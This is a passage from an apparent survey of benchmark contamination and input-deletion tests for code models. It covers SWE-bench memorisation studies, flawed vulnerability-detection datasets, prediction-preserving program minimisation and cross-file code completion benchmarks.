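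Removing the file list gives a cleaner comparison. With the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one edited file about equally often on SWE-bench Verified and on the January issues from SWE-rebench, so the two sets seem to be similarly hard. Without the list, its success rate fell by a relative 13% on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on SWE-rebench. The model evidently knew how the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified arrange their files. But it could have learned that without seeing any of the issues, so this result is weaker evidence of contamination than the results on newer issues in Liang and colleagues' study.

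### Rewriting a missing function

Liang and colleagues' second task is closer to a deletion test. They removed the functions that developers had changed to resolve each issue. The model had to write the missing functions, given their names, the issue and the rest of the file. The researchers then measured how many five-token sequences in the model's code also appear in the developers' corrected version.

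Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap of the eight models tested. It reached 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects.

Some overlap is normal, because two programmers who fix the same function will write some of the same code. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) reject similarity as a test of memory in *BenchChecker*, because a model can infer something close to the original fix from the issue, or remember the idea of a fix but write it differently. The 34.9% is therefore informative only when compared with the lower figures.

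Liang and colleagues also measured whether the model's code was closer to the corrected function or the buggy original. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's code overlapped 6.2 points more with the corrected version than with the buggy one. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the buggy version, even though they were given the issue and asked to fix it. We'd expect this if the models were partly recalling the project from training, since their training data would mostly contain the function as it was before the fix.

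In a third task, the models saw only the code leading up to a change, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of cases. Liang and colleagues report this only for SWE-bench Verified, so it's unclear how many of the blocks were short and easy to predict.

*E2E-SWE* (2026) withholds all of the original code and has agents build an entire project from a specification. For each of the 186 tasks, the researchers calculated the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original project. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. Matching 12 tokens in a row by chance is much less likely than matching five, so at least some recent models can reproduce large parts of a public project from memory.

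### Disguising the project

A model that can recall code doesn't necessarily rely on recall when it is given the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both the ability to recall code and the reliance on recall in four newer models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In the first experiment, experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece, without the project, and looked for correct details in its output that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and gave parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The experiment didn't include issues from outside the benchmark for comparison, and some of the details, such as file names, may have been good guesses.

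Then they gave coding agents a disguised version of the full project. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. These changes lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop.

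To check whether the disguise just made the code harder to follow, Chen and colleagues also applied it to issues opened after the models' release. The agents needed more steps, but their success rate didn't fall. Harder names alone should have lowered it on these issues as well as on SWE-bench Verified, so the models probably did benefit from recognising the benchmark's projects.

The benefit from contaminated tasks may be shrinking. Wu and colleagues flagged a task as contaminated if the project seemed to be in the model's training data and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Leaving out the flagged tasks lowered the top ten submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. The loss was about 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025.

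Wu and colleagues take the trend as a sign that newer models generalise better. But they kept only tasks whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote, and these tasks may be harder than average.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

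One problem was that many of the tests reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details of the developers' solution that the issue never mentioned. A model that solved every task except the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

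The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the developers' fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone and included the line numbers of the change. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the extent of the problem is hard to judge from this experiment.

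The two problems make each other worse. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that works out a correct fix from the code will fail unless it happens to choose that name, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

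OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, where the same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, but the fixes for the remaining tasks were public before the models were trained, so the models could still have memorised them. Anthropic instead screens several SWE-bench sets for problems that a model seems to have memorised and leaves them out of its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

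### Security datasets that leave out the callers

Many security benchmarks withhold code by design. The model sees a single function and has to decide whether it contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 88% define the task this way.

One function in these datasets, from TensorFlow Lite, divides by an argument called `num_splits`. The program can crash if a caller passes zero, but the function is safe if every caller checks the value first. The function's own code doesn't show whether callers do this, just as an incomplete program under completion semantics can stand for both safe and unsafe programs.

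To find out how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three popular datasets. Only 151 were the source of a vulnerability, and none of those could be identified without looking at other code. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled as secure, and for 82 of them they could invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

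Classifiers nevertheless score well on some of these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each function, not the word order. The table compares its F1 score with the best published result and with the score from labeling every function vulnerable, which follows from the share of vulnerable labels in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published | Word counts only | Always "vulnerable" |
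|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

BigVul is open to shortcuts, since a classifier can get most of the top score without being able to follow code. F1 scores on Devign mean little because always answering "vulnerable" does about as well. Accuracy is more useful there. A classifier based on word counts reached 63%, the best published system reached 68%, and always answering "secure" reached 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so they can't explain the best system's score of 0.48.

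Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown which clues the published systems use. A system could also legitimately do better than chance on these datasets, because a function that never checks its arguments is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does, even if the callers are missing.

That defence is hard to accept for BigVul because many of its labels are wrong. In a sample of 100 BigVul functions labelled as vulnerable, only 39 were vulnerable. If that sample is typical and the "secure" labels are right, a perfect detector would disagree with 61% of the "vulnerable" labels and get an F1 score of about 0.56. A system that scores 0.96 must have learned to predict the labels, including the wrong ones. Developers had edited about half of the mislabelled functions only because a fix elsewhere required it, for example to pass along an extra argument.

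### Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, had already used deletion to examine vulnerability detectors. Instead of averaging over every combination of deleted lines, they searched for one small piece of each program that was enough to keep the model's prediction:

1. Take a program that the model correctly calls vulnerable.
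2. Delete large pieces first and then smaller ones. Keep a deletion only if the remaining code still compiles, has no new bugs and still gets the answer "vulnerable".
3. Stop when no single token can go without breaking one of these conditions.
4. Check whether the original flaw is still there, mainly with an automatic bug finder called Infer.

The search method, delta debugging, comes from software engineering, where developers first used it to shrink long bug reports for the Mozilla browser.

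In one example, the program copies 11 characters into a buffer meant for 10. The shortened version keeps the variables and a loop but omits the line that does the copying. The model still labeled it vulnerable, so that answer didn't require the flaw to be in the code.

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a model detects. Suneja and colleagues proposed a stricter version, signal-aware recall, which counts a detection only if the flaw survives the shrinking. They tested three small neural networks. These are the results for the one that reads code as a graph:

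| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, computer-generated programs | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet, artificial test cases | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The near-perfect scores on artificial programs fell the most. Although the three networks are built very differently, they still detected the flaw in mostly the same artificial programs. This suggests that they had learned the same quirks of the data.

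As with partial-input baselines, a model that gives the same answer without the flaw may still have used the flaw when it was given the full program. The shrunken programs also compile but look strange, and a model that can only answer "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" cannot indicate that.

Other errors inflate the model's score. The search stops at the first version it can't shrink any further, even though a smaller one without the flaw might exist. Suneja and colleagues therefore treat signal-aware recall as an upper limit.

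### Completing code with and without the other files

In code completion, a model finishes a statement that a programmer has started. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 unfinished statements from 1,002 projects. Each statement uses something that another file in the same project defines.

In one example, a programmer is writing a test whose name suggests a method called `convert_camel_to_snake`. A model that saw only the current file called that method, but it doesn't exist. The real name, `camel_to_snake`, is in another file, and the model used it once the prompt included that file's code.

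The table shows how often StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, completed the statement exactly. In the last row, the search tool had access to the correct completion. This wouldn't be possible in practice, but it gives an idea of how much improving retrieval could help.

| Code in the prompt | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current file only | 8.8% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
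| Plus code from a search of the project | 15.7% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 13.6% |
| Plus code from a search that used the answer | 21.0% | 19.9% | 11.0% | 20.1% |

Without the other files, StarCoder's accuracy in Python is 44% lower than with an ordinary search and 58% lower than with the search that used the answer. By the standards of a deletion test, this task depends heavily on the code provided.

Part of the gap comes from how Ding and colleagues built the benchmark. Before publication, they ran what was in effect a deletion test, having a small version of StarCoder complete every statement from the current file alone and discarding the fewer than 10% that it got right. Other benchmarks could copy this step, although it removes only the statements that one small model can complete this way. The full-sized StarCoder still completed almost 9% of the remaining Python statements without the other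 files.

A higher score with more code doesn't prove that the model used the definition it needed. In *RepoBench* (2023), a similar benchmark, even randomly chosen code from other files raised scores significantly. Extra code from the project also helped with lines that use nothing from another file, perhaps because it showed the model the project's naming and layout conventions. To find out whether the model uses a particular definition, a tester should therefore replace it with unrelated code of the same length from the same project, so that only the definition is missing.
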